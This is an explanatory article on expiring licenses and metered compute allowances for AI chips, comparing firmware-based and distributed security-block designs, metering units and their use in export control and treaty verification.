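# Expiring licenses and metered compute allowances for AI chips

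## Why an AI chip would need a license that expires

A chip license is a small signed file that lets one specific AI chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work. When that allowance runs out, the chip stops or runs at a reduced level until its owner loads a new license. Several proposals for governing AI, most of them from 2024 or later, would build this requirement into the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Such schemes are usually called offline licensing, because the chip needs a supply of valid licenses but no permanent network connection.

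AI chips, or accelerators, are processors specialised in the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network's work. Much of the literature uses Nvidia's H100 as its example. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention more than 100,000 H100s as the sort of number a leading developer trains on. They also explain that people who want to govern AI look to hardware because data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, while chips are physical objects whose supply is dominated by a few firms: Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML and some others in chipmaking machines.

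Governments already use this bottleneck through export controls, which determine who may buy the chips. But export controls apply only to shipments. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out that they do nothing to limit a chip's misuse once a smuggler has it.

An AI chip would need a license that expires because a government or manufacturer can't rely on switching it off remotely. James Petrie explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that nobody can reliably get an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. The proposals therefore let the chip run only while it keeps receiving permission, much as a deadman's handle brakes a train when the driver lets go. A thief can't keep the chip running by isolating it, because it stops when its license expires. An honest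 owner with a broken connection faces the same shutdown, because the chip can't distinguish a license that the authorities refused from one that got lost on the way.

A chip license is data that the chip checks before it will compute, whereas an export license is a government's permission for a company to export chips. O'Gara and colleagues call the two unrelated. They are separate mechanisms, but a government could link them by renewing an exported chip's chip license only while the buyer keeps to the terms of the sale.

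### From export controls to chip designs

The idea grew out of US export policy. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, announced new controls on advanced computing, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing equipment (Kendler 2022). BIS tightened those controls in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In the same rule, it invited proposals for hardware that would limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and said that chips with such a limit could be exempted from the controls.

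BIS gave the example of a set of up to 256 accelerators that exchange data quickly with each other but can communicate with anything outside the set at no more than one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. This limit was meant to prevent a buyer from usefully joining many sets into one large training machine. The request also welcomed other hardware-based ideas, and two reports from January 2024 proposed licensing.

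Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the first, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed "operating licenses" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip would check for an up-to-date license and block the chip if it found none. Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote the second, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle repeats the BIS request almost word for word.

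Both reports surveyed a range of mechanisms and left the detailed design of a licensing scheme to others. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed one that existing chips might receive as an update to their firmware, the low-level software that loads when a chip starts and controls its hardware. The 2025 paper went further and proposed building thousands of small checking circuits into future chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, catalogues 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI and finds that engineers have largely not examined the ones in policy proposals.

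### What a signature can show, and what it cannot

Chip licensing relies on public-key signatures. The signer, which is the body or group of bodies whose approval is required, signs a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the signer and that nobody has altered it. A chip can therefore check a license offline if it stores the public key in memory that its owner cannot change. The chip also holds no secret that its owner could use to forge a license, an advantage that Petrie's 2025 paper stresses.

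Secure boot applies the same kind of check to firmware. Before the chip starts, it verifies that the manufacturer signed the code it is about to load. Without this protection, an owner could avoid the license requirement by loading altered firmware that omits it. Secure boot is common, and the H100 has it, according to an Nvidia product brief cited in Petrie's 2024 paper.

A genuine license could still do harm if a chip accepted it twice. One defense is a nonce, a number used only once. The chip generates a random number, the owner sends it to the signer, and the signer returns a license valid only for that number. A copy of last month's license then fails because the chip has since generated a new number.

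With attestation, the device does the signing. It collects facts about its own state, signs them with its private key, and sends them to an outsider, who checks the signature with the device's public key. CNAS notes that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. A regulator with good attestation may seem not to need licenses.

Attestation at start-up typically covers the firmware, version and settings the chip loaded, so it doesn't show how the chip is used afterward. If a report at nine in the morning shows approved firmware, that report is the same whether the chip spends the next month training a weapons model or rendering film scenes. O'Gara and colleagues give the specific firmware on the device as their example of what attestation measures, and they add that the chip would also need meters to produce signed statements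 about how much computing took place.

A counted allowance limits how much computing a chip can do in that unobserved period. A chip with an allowance of *N* units of work can do at most *N* more, whatever the work is for, before someone outside has to agree to a renewal, and *M* such chips can do at most *M* × *N*. The sample license in Petrie's 2024 paper grants 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts a little under seven days. A thief who took 10,000 chips just after renewal, and who had no spare licenses, could get about 187 chip-years of computing out of them, which is as much as a cluster of 100,000 chips does in about 16 hours.

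The ceiling limits how much computation a chip can do but doesn't show what the computation is for. It also works only if the chip is running the firmware that does the counting, which start-up attestation can establish. A regulator would therefore probably want both the ceiling and attestation.

### License, meter and limiting action

The RAND report, as O'Gara and colleagues summarise it, breaks a licensing scheme into three components. The license sets how much work the chip may do, and it can also identify the chip and include its own license number. The meter is the circuit or firmware that counts use against the allowance. RAND suggests counting measures such as elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or the volume of data moved to memory, many of which modern accelerators already track. The third component is the limiting action, which takes effect when the allowance reaches zero.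 RAND calls it a "throttling action", though it can shut the chip down entirely as well as slow it or restrict a single capability, such as memory transfers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds the option of keeping a basic set of safe operations available without a license.

A failure in any one of the three components is enough to defeat the scheme. An owner who could forge a license would not need to tamper with the meter, and one who could make the meter undercount could exceed the allowance under a genuine license. If the owner could disable the limiting action, neither the license nor the meter would matter. A reviewer therefore has to check all three components, because evidence that the signatures are sound covers only the license.

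Some commercial chips already have similar controls. Intel's On Demand program requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain chip functions. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Petrie thinks this was probably harder to engineer than a basic license, because the chip had to distinguish mining from other work, while a basic license only turns the whole chip on or off. But CNAS warns that commercial versions of such security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which is the kind of attacker a government would need them to stop.

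### What the license is for

Supporters claim four uses for chip licenses, and the most straightforward is to deter theft and smuggling. A stolen chip would run until its allowance was gone and then be worth little. Smuggling is harder to stop this way, because the signer may still be willing to renew licenses for the nominal owner. But someone would have to keep applying for them under false pretences, as Petrie points out, whereas smuggling now takes only one successful deception. An inspector who found the chips missing could also have the renewals stopped.

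How much expiring licenses would achieve depends on what the smuggled chips are for. In 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald forecast that buyers with links to China might smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025 if enforcement did not change. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) compared that forecast with the number of chips AI developers needed at the time, which was thousands to tens of thousands for a leading general-purpose model but only tens to hundreds for a specialised model in a field such as protein prediction. A scheme that disabled nine out of ten smuggled chips would badly hurt a project to build a leading general-purpose model, but developers of a specialised model might well have enough working chips left.

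Enforcing the terms of an export requires more of the licensing mechanism, because the buyer may misuse a chip that is in its declared location. CNAS suggested starting with firmware-based licenses on chips sold to countries with a high risk of diversion, as an extra precaution on sales that were going ahead anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists possible conditions for renewing a license: reports of the chip's activity, its location, and its compliance with other on-chip limits. It notes that a chip with no internet connection could still receive its license on a physical drive.

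There is also a commercial argument for this use, since Petrie expects that chipmakers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise block. Allowing those sales is risky, because buyers the government distrusted enough to bar would already have the chips if the licensing mechanism failed.

An emergency stop would apply even to owners who have done nothing wrong. Petrie's 2025 paper describes a hypothetical case in which a leading laboratory finds that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of creating biological weapons. Regulators could respond by refusing to renew anyone's licenses, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "pause button". The pause would not be immediate, because each chip runs until its own allowance is gone. A chip that received a month's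 allowance yesterday has most of a month left. A general license requirement also acts as a remote off-switch for all use of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a narrower alternative, which is to require licenses only for high-risk actions.

States could also use licenses to back an agreement among themselves. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a national regulator or treaty body sets computation quotas and approves or denies each renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for the other party to the agreement to hold the signing key. If several governments can sign licenses and any one signature is enough, no single government can cut another off, but each can keep licensing its own chips even if the others object. Requiring all the signatures, or a majority, prevents a government from licensing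 its chips alone but lets other governments cut it off.

Licenses used to enforce a treaty also face the most capable opponents. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and attackers who spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A company with a few racks of diverted chips probably belongs to one of the first two groups, while a state that has decided to break out of an agreement may belong to the third. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates security against state actors as very unlikely for licenses that work through firmware on today's chips. Security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might compensate for this weakness, but only if the state lets inspectors in.

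## How a chip checks a license

Two designs by Petrie are detailed enough to trace a license from the signer to the chip. The 2024 firmware design is for existing chips, and the 2025 block design is for future ones.

In both designs, people decide on renewals and the chip enforces their decisions. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models the governance of AI agents, describes this division as a slow loop for decisions and a fast loop for enforcement. The chip only has to check that a license is genuine, unused and meant for that chip.

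### The firmware design

A license in the firmware design is a small file with three entries: a device ID, which names one chip; a license ID, which is a serial number; and an allowance, which Petrie counts in clock cycles. The regulator signs the file. Each time the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware, and the firmware then goes through these steps:

1. It looks in the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a license that passes four tests. The device ID must match the chip. The license ID must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be a sensible number (not a negative one, for example). The signature must fit both the contents of the file and the regulator's public key.
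2. If no license passes, the firmware sends an error message with a request for more licenses, and the chip refuses to compute.
3. If a license passes, the firmware records its ID in secure memory and then adds the allowance to the meter.
4. While the chip works, the meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Ideally the memory holds several licenses, so that the chip can move on to the next one without interrupting its owner's work.

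In step 3, the firmware writes to memory before it adds the allowance. If it added the allowance first and the write then failed, the chip would be running on a license that it could accept again later. O'Gara and colleagues warn more generally that designers must plan for an owner who times a power cut to disrupt the chip's record-keeping.

The rule about license IDs saves memory because the chip stores one number instead of a list of every license it has used. A chip that has used license 7 will accept license 8 or 12, but never 7 or 6, so an owner who loads licenses out of order forfeits the ones skipped. The comparison has to be strict, as in Petrie's version, where the new ID must be larger than the last. O'Gara and colleagues restate the scheme with the chip rejecting any license ID *lower* than the last one, and a chip that followed this wording literally would accept its latest license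 repeatedly.

The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. If an owner swapped in a different key, the signature would no longer match and secure boot would reject the firmware. But this makes the regulator depend on the manufacturer, since anyone who can sign firmware can replace the regulator's key or leave out the license check.

### Why a restart wastes the rest of a license

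In the firmware design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off. Petrie's sample license lasts about a week, so an owner who restarted a chip halfway through would lose more than three days of use. The regulator loses nothing, but owners of large clusters would notice the loss because they restart chips for maintenance and after faults.

The loss occurs because the remaining allowance is harder to protect in storage than the record of used licenses. That record only goes up, and hardware can enforce this physically, for instance with fuses that can't be restored once burned. The remaining allowance goes down as the chip works and up when a license arrives, so it needs rewritable memory. An owner who could write to that memory from outside could put back an earlier, higher value. Signing the saved value wouldn't prevent this, because the earlier value would also have a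 genuine signature.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a component that can be used to avoid this problem. A monotonic counter can increase but never decrease, and it keeps its value when the power is off. A chip could use one such counter for the total work it has ever been licensed to do and another for the total it has ever done, since neither total needs to go down. If the chip has received three licenses of 10^15 cycles each and has run for 2.4 × 10^15 cycles, it has 0.6 × 10^15 cycles left.

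Clock cycles pass too quickly for a chip to save the count after each one. Flash memory, the likely place to keep the total, is slow to write and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the final value when the power fails. They also mention rounding the count up at each start. If the chip saved hourly and rounded up by an hour, the owner would lose no more than an hour's use with each restart.

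Petrie also describes a variant for chips without spare secure memory. Each time it starts, the chip generates a request containing random data, which the owner forwards to the regulator. If the regulator has already approved the chip, it can sign the request immediately. The chip then runs for a set number of operations before it needs a new license. The random data serves as a nonce, so the chip doesn't need to keep a record of past licenses.

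The drawback is that somebody has to contact the regulator every time a chip starts. The variant also still needs some secure memory to store the oldest firmware version the chip may load. Otherwise, the chip's owner could go back to a version without the license check.

### The block design

The firmware design has one check per chip, and an attacker who gets past it can use the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes spreading the check over thousands of security blocks, which are small circuits scattered among the ones that do the computing. The main aim is to stop a well-funded secret group, such as a clandestine billion-dollar project, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. Stopping a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

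Each block keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and other circuitry on the chip collects the blocks' nonces and sends them to the signer, probably through the owner. The signer returns a signed license for each nonce. The block checks the license's signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, adds a specified amount to its allowance. Each operation that passes through the block subtracts one from the allowance, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip from working.

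That part has to be essential to the chip. A block might add numbers or route data. In the paper's smallest example, the block reads the first bit of an address and sends the data left for a 0 and right for a 1. If a few of these switches stop, the chip still runs but gives wrong answers. An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the useful logic inside them, and Petrie suggests placing the two kinds of transistor side by side to make that harder. The designers would also have to audit the chip's layout to make sure every route for data passes through several blocks.

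The collecting circuitry needs much less protection, because a block treats everything outside itself as untrusted. Altered firmware could lose the nonces or scramble the replies, but that would only leave the chip without a license.

Commenters in an online discussion, *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, describe a very similar scheme of "toll units" and explain why the check has to happen inside the processor. If a separate chip did the checking, it would have to send the processor a signal clearing it to run. An attacker could copy that signal and send it again, and the processor would accept it unless something inside it could recognise a repeat.

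Scattering the checks creates a reliability problem. A chip with 10,000 blocks needs nearly all of them to work, or its legitimate owner gets faulty results. If one block in a million failed, independently of the others, about one chip in a hundred would contain a failed block. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could lock out honest owners, but expects the methods that make a chip's other components reliable to work here too.

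### Checking the numbers

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block. Petrie cites a compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature method, that needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

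The rounding leaves only about 4,000 transistors for everything else in the block, including the allowance counter and the memory for the nonce. The random-number generator needs about 70 of them. Even if each block were twice as large as Petrie estimates, 10,000 blocks would make up only 1% of the chip's transistors, so space is probably not the main obstacle. It is harder to fit thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout without slowing the chip down, and Petrie suggests putting them where timing is less tight.

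The paper's estimate of the risk from repeated nonces contains an arithmetic error. If a block produced the same nonce twice, an old license would work again. To estimate the chance of that, a footnote counts past licenses by multiplying 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licenses per block per day, and five years of 365 days. It gives the total as about 36 trillion, but the product is 3.65 trillion. Ten thousand blocks per chip, the number in the area estimate, would give about 36 trillion, so the error may come from mixing up the two block counts.

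The slip doesn't affect the conclusion. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The chance that a new nonce matches any of 3.65 trillion earlier ones is about 10^-26, and with 36 trillion it is about 10^-25. The chance that any two nonces match over the whole five years is higher, but still only about two in a trillion with the larger number. These figures assume that the generator is truly random. If someone biased the generator, or if it failed, it could repeat a nonce far sooner, so the paper suggests combining several sources of randomness.

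The volume of nonces could be a practical concern. The paper gives a figure of roughly 10 kilobytes per chip, which is consistent with 1,000 blocks that each need a 16-byte nonce. With 10,000 blocks it would be 160 kilobytes, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would have to send 16 gigabytes at every renewal. Petrie notes that owners may worry about leaks, especially in air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. A guard who inspects the outgoing file can't easily distinguish real nonces from encrypted secrets, because both look random.

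### Blocks that rely on different assumptions

Thousands of identical blocks protect well against an attacker who has to alter each one physically, but not against one who exploits a flaw in their shared design. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several types of block on one chip, so that an attacker who finds a weakness in one type would still face the others.

One type avoids random numbers, whose quality is difficult to verify. It forms each nonce from the block's own ID and a count of the licenses it has accepted, so no nonce repeats as long as the count keeps rising. The block stores the count in antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage changes permanently. One license a day for five years would use 1,825 of them, and the paper allows for 2,000. But the high voltage comes from outside the block, and an attacker might disable it. A careful design would presumably have the block confirm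 that the count has risen before granting any allowance.

Another type avoids public-key signatures, because a large enough quantum computer could forge the common kinds and their replacements are still under review. Each block instead shares a 256-bit secret key with the signer and uses AES, a standard cipher, to check the reply. Unlike the public key in the main design, a shared key can create licenses as well as check them, so anyone who extracted it could license that block indefinitely. Giving every block its own key limits the damage to one block, but the signer must guard a list of all the keys. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion keys, or about 320 gigabytes.

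The last type uses no cryptography. During manufacture, each block receives 10,000 secret bits, and the signer keeps a copy. To renew, the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid license has to contain the bits stored there. Each license reveals up to 50 bits of the secret to anyone recording the licenses, so these blocks can't renew very often. With monthly renewals and some restarts, Petrie allows for about 100 licenses in five years, which would expose at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret.

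An attacker would then know, on average, 25 of the 50 bits in the next request and would have to guess the other 25, which leaves about 34 million (2^25) possibilities. If the block enforced a one-second delay per attempt, trying them all would take a little over a year. Some requests will fall mostly on bits the attacker already knows, so a designer would want a comfortable margin. The margin is much smaller than with a 128-bit nonce, but this type of block would keep working even if every cipher on the chip failed.

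### What stops each kind of misuse

Both designs use a signature to stop forged licenses, except in the blocks that use a shared secret. This works only if the signer's private key stays private, which is the responsibility of whoever runs the scheme, and if the chip's owner can't change the public key on the chip. The public key is harder to alter in the block design because it is in the wiring rather than in firmware. But a key in the wiring is also permanent, so if the signer ever needed to replace it, chips already in use could not be updated.

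The firmware design prevents reuse by keeping a record of past license IDs, which is only as secure as the memory that holds it. Petrie considers ordinary flash memory too easy to overwrite and prefers spare fuses, although their number limits how many licenses a chip can ever accept. The H100 must have some protected memory, because its product brief lists protection against old firmware, but it isn't clear how much of that memory is free. The block design keeps no such record and relies on its random-number generator to prevent reuse.

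Without a safeguard, a license for one chip might be copied and used on thousands of others. The firmware design prevents this with the device ID, as long as the ID is unique and the owner can't change it. In the block design, a license works only on the block that generated the nonce. But a random nonce doesn't identify the chip it came from, so the signer would need attestation or an inspection to find out whether the block is in a registered data center or in a smuggled chip. If the nonce contains a block ID, as in the type without random numbers, the signer knows which block the license is limited to.

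An owner could avoid the license check by loading older firmware that predates it. Secure boot would accept this firmware because the manufacturer signed it. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number on the chip, which can only increase, and refusing to load anything older. The manufacturer can raise the number on new chips before they leave the factory. For chips already sold, the owner has to raise it when installing the update, and the regulator can then use attestation to confirm that this happened.

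Rollback protection works only if every version above the minimum is sound. If one release has a flaw, chips that still accept it remain exposed until their owners install a corrected version and raise the minimum again. One commenter in *Some hard problems with anti tampering* suggests that the signer could refuse to renew a license until the owner proves that the chip has the new firmware. But refusing renewal has no effect on an owner who never installed the licensing firmware. The block design mostly avoids the problem because old firmware can't remove a circuit, but no update can repair a faulty circuit.

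Stockpiling is the hardest of these to rule out, because the owner does nothing irregular until renewals stop. In the firmware design, a chip with ten unused week-long licenses could run for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. A stockpile also helps an honest owner whose connection fails. Petrie proposes making owners prove by attestation that they have used their old licenses before they receive new ones, and the paper rates this feature as only of medium importance. That rating may be right for deterring theft, but it seems too low for an emergency stop, because a larger stockpile delays the stop.

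O'Gara and colleagues suggest a clock that keeps actual time, so that the chip could reject a license after its expiration date. Licenses saved for later use would then eventually expire. The clock would have to stay accurate as the temperature changes, resist attempts to slow it down, and keep running when the chip has no power, so it would probably need a battery inside a protected enclosure.

Nonces prevent an owner from collecting licenses in advance, because a license can't be made until the chip has generated the nonce for it. But an owner might still build up a reserve of allowance inside the chip. In Petrie's description, each valid license adds to the block's allowance, with no maximum. An owner who renewed every day and used little could accumulate months of allowance, as long as the chip stayed on. The designer could prevent this by capping the counter, or the signer could limit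 how often it signs for each chip, provided it knows which chip each request comes from.

### Choosing between the designs

| | Firmware, stored licenses | Firmware, request at each start | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped use | Easy: the owner brings in licenses on a drive | Possible, but every restart needs an exchange with the signer | Possible, but every restart and renewal sends out a nonce from each block |
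| Secure memory | Essential for the firmware version, device ID and last license ID | Still necessary for the firmware version | Unnecessary in the main type of block |
| Stockpiling | Possible unless attestation or a clock prevents it | Impossible with license files | Impossible with license files, but a reserve can build up in the chip |
| Single point of failure | The firmware and the key that signs it | The firmware and the key that signs it | No single circuit, but blocks of one type share a design and usually a public key |

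*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists air-gapped sites among the practical problems that hardware governance has yet to solve, but argues that it can accommodate them. Stored licenses suit such sites best. The owner collects the chips' device IDs once and sends them to the regulator, which Petrie says could be as simple as an email. After that, the site only has to bring licenses in. This advantage shrinks if the regulator wants to prevent stockpiling, because the site then has to send out regular attestation reports before it can receive new licenses. A clock would avoid these reports but would require extra hardware in the chip.

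A single point of failure matters most when an attacker can easily exploit it on thousands of chips. Petrie makes this the main test for the firmware design. By that test, a software flaw is worse than a weakness that requires delicate work on each chip, because a flaw in one firmware release could affect every chip that runs it. The block design forces an attacker to do physical work on every chip unless the blocks share a flaw, and the extra types of block are meant to guard against that.

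Ansari considers the block design weak because its circuits lie exposed all over the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* instead describes one "guarantee processor" that checks licenses inside a tamper-proof enclosure. An enclosure is easier to harden, but an attacker who gets through it has defeated the only check. The guarantee processor also sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and Ansari found no published work on how much this would slow the chip. Ansari still prefers the enclosed processor for international verification, while Petrie argues that altering thousands of tiny circuits without breaking the chip would be harder than breaching the enclosure. Settling that disagreement would require testing attacks on real chips of both kinds.

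## What the meter should count

A license has to state its allowance in some unit, and the chip has to measure that unit in a way its owner can't falsify. The firmware design counts clock cycles, while each block in the block design counts the operations that pass through it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a regulator sets quotas of arithmetic operations or issues licenses that last for a fixed time. These units limit different things, and if the unit is badly chosen, a chip might use up its license without doing any useful work, or do far more computing than the regulator expected.

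| Unit | What it stands for | What the chip needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | How long the owner has permission | A protected clock with its own power source | A chip in storage uses up its license as fast as a busy one |
| Powered-on time | How long the chip was available for work | A steady timer, and memory that keeps the total | An idle hour costs as much as a busy one |
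| Clock cycles | Roughly, time in use | A cycle counter | Idle cycles count too, and newer chips do more in each cycle |
| Arithmetic operations | The amount of calculation | Counters in the arithmetic units | Operations on short and long numbers aren't equivalent |
| Memory traffic | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and training data | A byte counter at the memory connection | Work that does a lot of arithmetic on little data looks small |
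| Traffic between chips | Chips working together, as in large training runs | A byte counter on every link | A chip working alone uses none |
| Energy | How hard the hardware is working | Protected current and voltage sensors | Newer chips do more with the same energy |

### How much work 10^15 cycles allow

The sample license in Petrie's 2024 paper grants 10^15 clock cycles. How long that lasts depends on the chip's clock rate. NVIDIA's product brief (2022) for the plug-in card version of the H100 lists a top speed of 1,755 MHz, or 1.755 billion cycles a second. At that speed, 10^15 cycles last about 570,000 seconds, or 6.6 days.

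To calculate how many operations fit into those 158 hours, a regulator also needs the chip's peak rate. On its H100 page, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. That figure assumes the chip can skip certain zeros in its calculations. Otherwise the rate is about half as high, or roughly 10^15 operations a second. The license therefore permits at most 5.7 × 10^20 operations. The true limit is slightly lower, because the peak rate is for a faster version of the H100 than the card whose clock rate appears above.

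Real workloads fall well short of the peak. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that training jobs on large clusters at the chipmaker averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks. They consider 35–50% healthy. At 20% of peak, the license would cover about 1.1 × 10^20 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. About 88,000 H100s running at 20% of peak could reach that threshold on one license each, as could about 35,000 running at 50%. A regulator who knew only how many licenses it had issued could estimate the total number of operations only to within a factor of two or three, even if every owner was honest.

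The uncertainty is greater for a single chip. Suppose two H100s receive the same license on Monday morning. One multiplies matrices at full speed all week, while the other sits idle with its clock running at the same rate. Both need a new license on Sunday night, although the first may have done 5.7 × 10^20 operations and the second almost none.

An owner can make the license last longer by running the chip more slowly. At the card's base speed of 1,125 MHz, it would last 247 hours, or more than ten days. But this doesn't increase the total arithmetic the license allows, because the maximum number of operations per cycle stays the same. Counting cycles is better in this respect than counting powered-on time, which would let an owner get more work out of each hour by speeding up the clock.

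The same number of cycles allows different amounts of work on different chips. According to NVIDIA, one of its newer Rubin processors can do 4 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 35 × 10^15 on the 4-bit numbers it offers for training. In 158 hours that comes to 2.3 × 10^21 and 2.0 × 10^22 operations, the latter being 35 times the H100's 16-bit ceiling. Since each license names one chip, the signer could compensate by giving faster models smaller allowances, but it would have to revise those allowances with every generation.

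### Why Petrie chose clock cycles

Petrie gives four reasons for counting clock cycles. Cycles are the closest available stand-in for the time a chip is in use, and that time is simple to write regulations about. The design only has to turn chips on or off, so it doesn't need a finer measure. Every AI chip can already count its cycles. Finally, a chip probably has several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering.

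O'Gara and colleagues report the first reason differently, saying that Petrie recommends cycles as an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training. That is a stronger claim than Petrie's, and the cluster measurements count against it, because a chip running at 20% of peak uses cycles at the same rate as one running at 50%. Cycles put an upper limit on operations but are a poor estimate of them. Petrie's original reasoning holds up well for deterring theft, which needs only an upper limit.

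The fourth reason is harder to put into practice. Pedersen and colleagues found that the main processor clock can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, even during a steady task, as the chip manages its heat and power. The matrix units may also have a different maximum clock rate from the rest of the processor. A check that required a fixed ratio between the clocks would therefore raise false alarms.

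Petrie notes that a failed check has to trigger something destructive, such as discarding the rest of the license, because otherwise an attacker could keep trying. A false alarm caused by a sudden change in temperature could therefore deprive an honest owner of most of a week's use. The designer would have to allow for normal variation, perhaps by comparing totals over a long period, but this also gives a careful attacker some room to cheat.

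The license also has to specify which clock's cycles are counted. The H100 card's memory runs at 1,593 MHz, so 10^15 memory cycles would last about 174 hours instead of 158.

### Expiry dates and trusted clocks

A cycle allowance has no end date, so a license file left unused for a year is still good for its full allowance. A regulator who stops all renewals can work out how much computing the outstanding licenses allow, but not when it will happen. A calendar expiry date, as in the time-limited licenses that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes, would set a deadline for that computing.

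An expiring license is hard to enforce because the chip has to know the date. If a license expires on 31 December and the owner can set the chip's clock back to 1 December every evening, the license never expires. An ordinary computer corrects its clock by asking a server on the internet, but an offline chip can't do that, and even a connected chip gets the time through a network that the owner controls.

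The clock needs its own power source, which the owner can't disconnect. If it shares the chip's power supply, protecting its settings isn't enough. An owner could unplug the chip on 2 December and plug it in again in March, and the clock would still read 2 December.

O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery that would have to keep the clock running through restarts, shipping and storage. They compare supplying power in transit to shipping frozen food. They also describe nested batteries. If someone removed a large battery outside the enclosure, a smaller one inside would trigger a protective response, after a delay long enough for routine maintenance. A capacitor could do the same if a battery ran down faster than expected.

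One proposal treats the clock as a kind of monotonic counter that adjusts its rate for temperature and pressure. Ordinary inaccuracy matters little, because a quartz crystal that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses only about ten minutes a year. Deliberate interference is a much greater concern, since an attacker might heat or cool the chip, or disturb its power supply, to slow the clock.

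O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could respond to suspicious sensor readings by deleting the private keys it uses for licensing or identification. That would also be drastic for an honest owner whose chip sat in a warehouse until its battery died, because the chip might never get another license unless the manufacturer had a secure way to restore it.

Cheaper methods could give a chip an approximate date. When it starts, the chip could send the signer a nonce, receive a signed statement of the time, and count forward from there. This needs no battery, but somebody has to contact the signer at every start. Alternatively, the chip could store the issue date of the newest license it has accepted and reject any license that expired before then. But that date wouldn't advance if the owner loaded no new licenses, so the owner could still use up an old stockpile of licenses.

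An expiry date and an allowance work well together because the date limits how long an unused license stays valid, and the allowance limits how much a busy chip can do before then. *Resourced Authority* includes both in each license, as a budget and a window with a start and an end. A chip without a trusted clock could enforce only the budget.

### Counting operations

If a treaty or regulation limits the amount of computing, as the EU threshold does, operations are the natural unit. They are harder to count than cycles, though recent measurements suggest that the hardware can count them fairly accurately.

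Pedersen and colleagues tested a method that uses two readings the chip already provides: the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores are active, and the clock rate. Tensor cores multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in AI. Multiplying the fraction by the ratio of the current clock rate to the maximum estimates how close the chip is to its peak. If the tensor cores are active in 40% of cycles and the clock is at 90% of its maximum, the chip is doing about 36% of its peak arithmetic.

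In controlled tests on two generations of chips, the method came within two percentage points of the true figure after correction for a known source of overcounting. The overcounting occurs because tensor cores process matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill any gaps with zeros, so they do more arithmetic than the program requires. For large matrices that fit the tiles well, the excess averaged 2–3% and reached about 9%. It could exceed 50% for matrices with fewer than 512 rows and columns, but large models rarely use matrices that small. If a license counted this padding, the owner would usually lose a few percent of the allowance.

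Relying on the owner's software would be worse. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 chips for which the software reported 54% of peak while the hardware readings showed 26%. The software's count was unintentionally wrong by a factor of two because its formula for counting operations didn't suit the model's design. Across 608 real training jobs, the hardware estimate and the software's figure had a correlation of 0.78, and some of the disagreement came from errors in the software.

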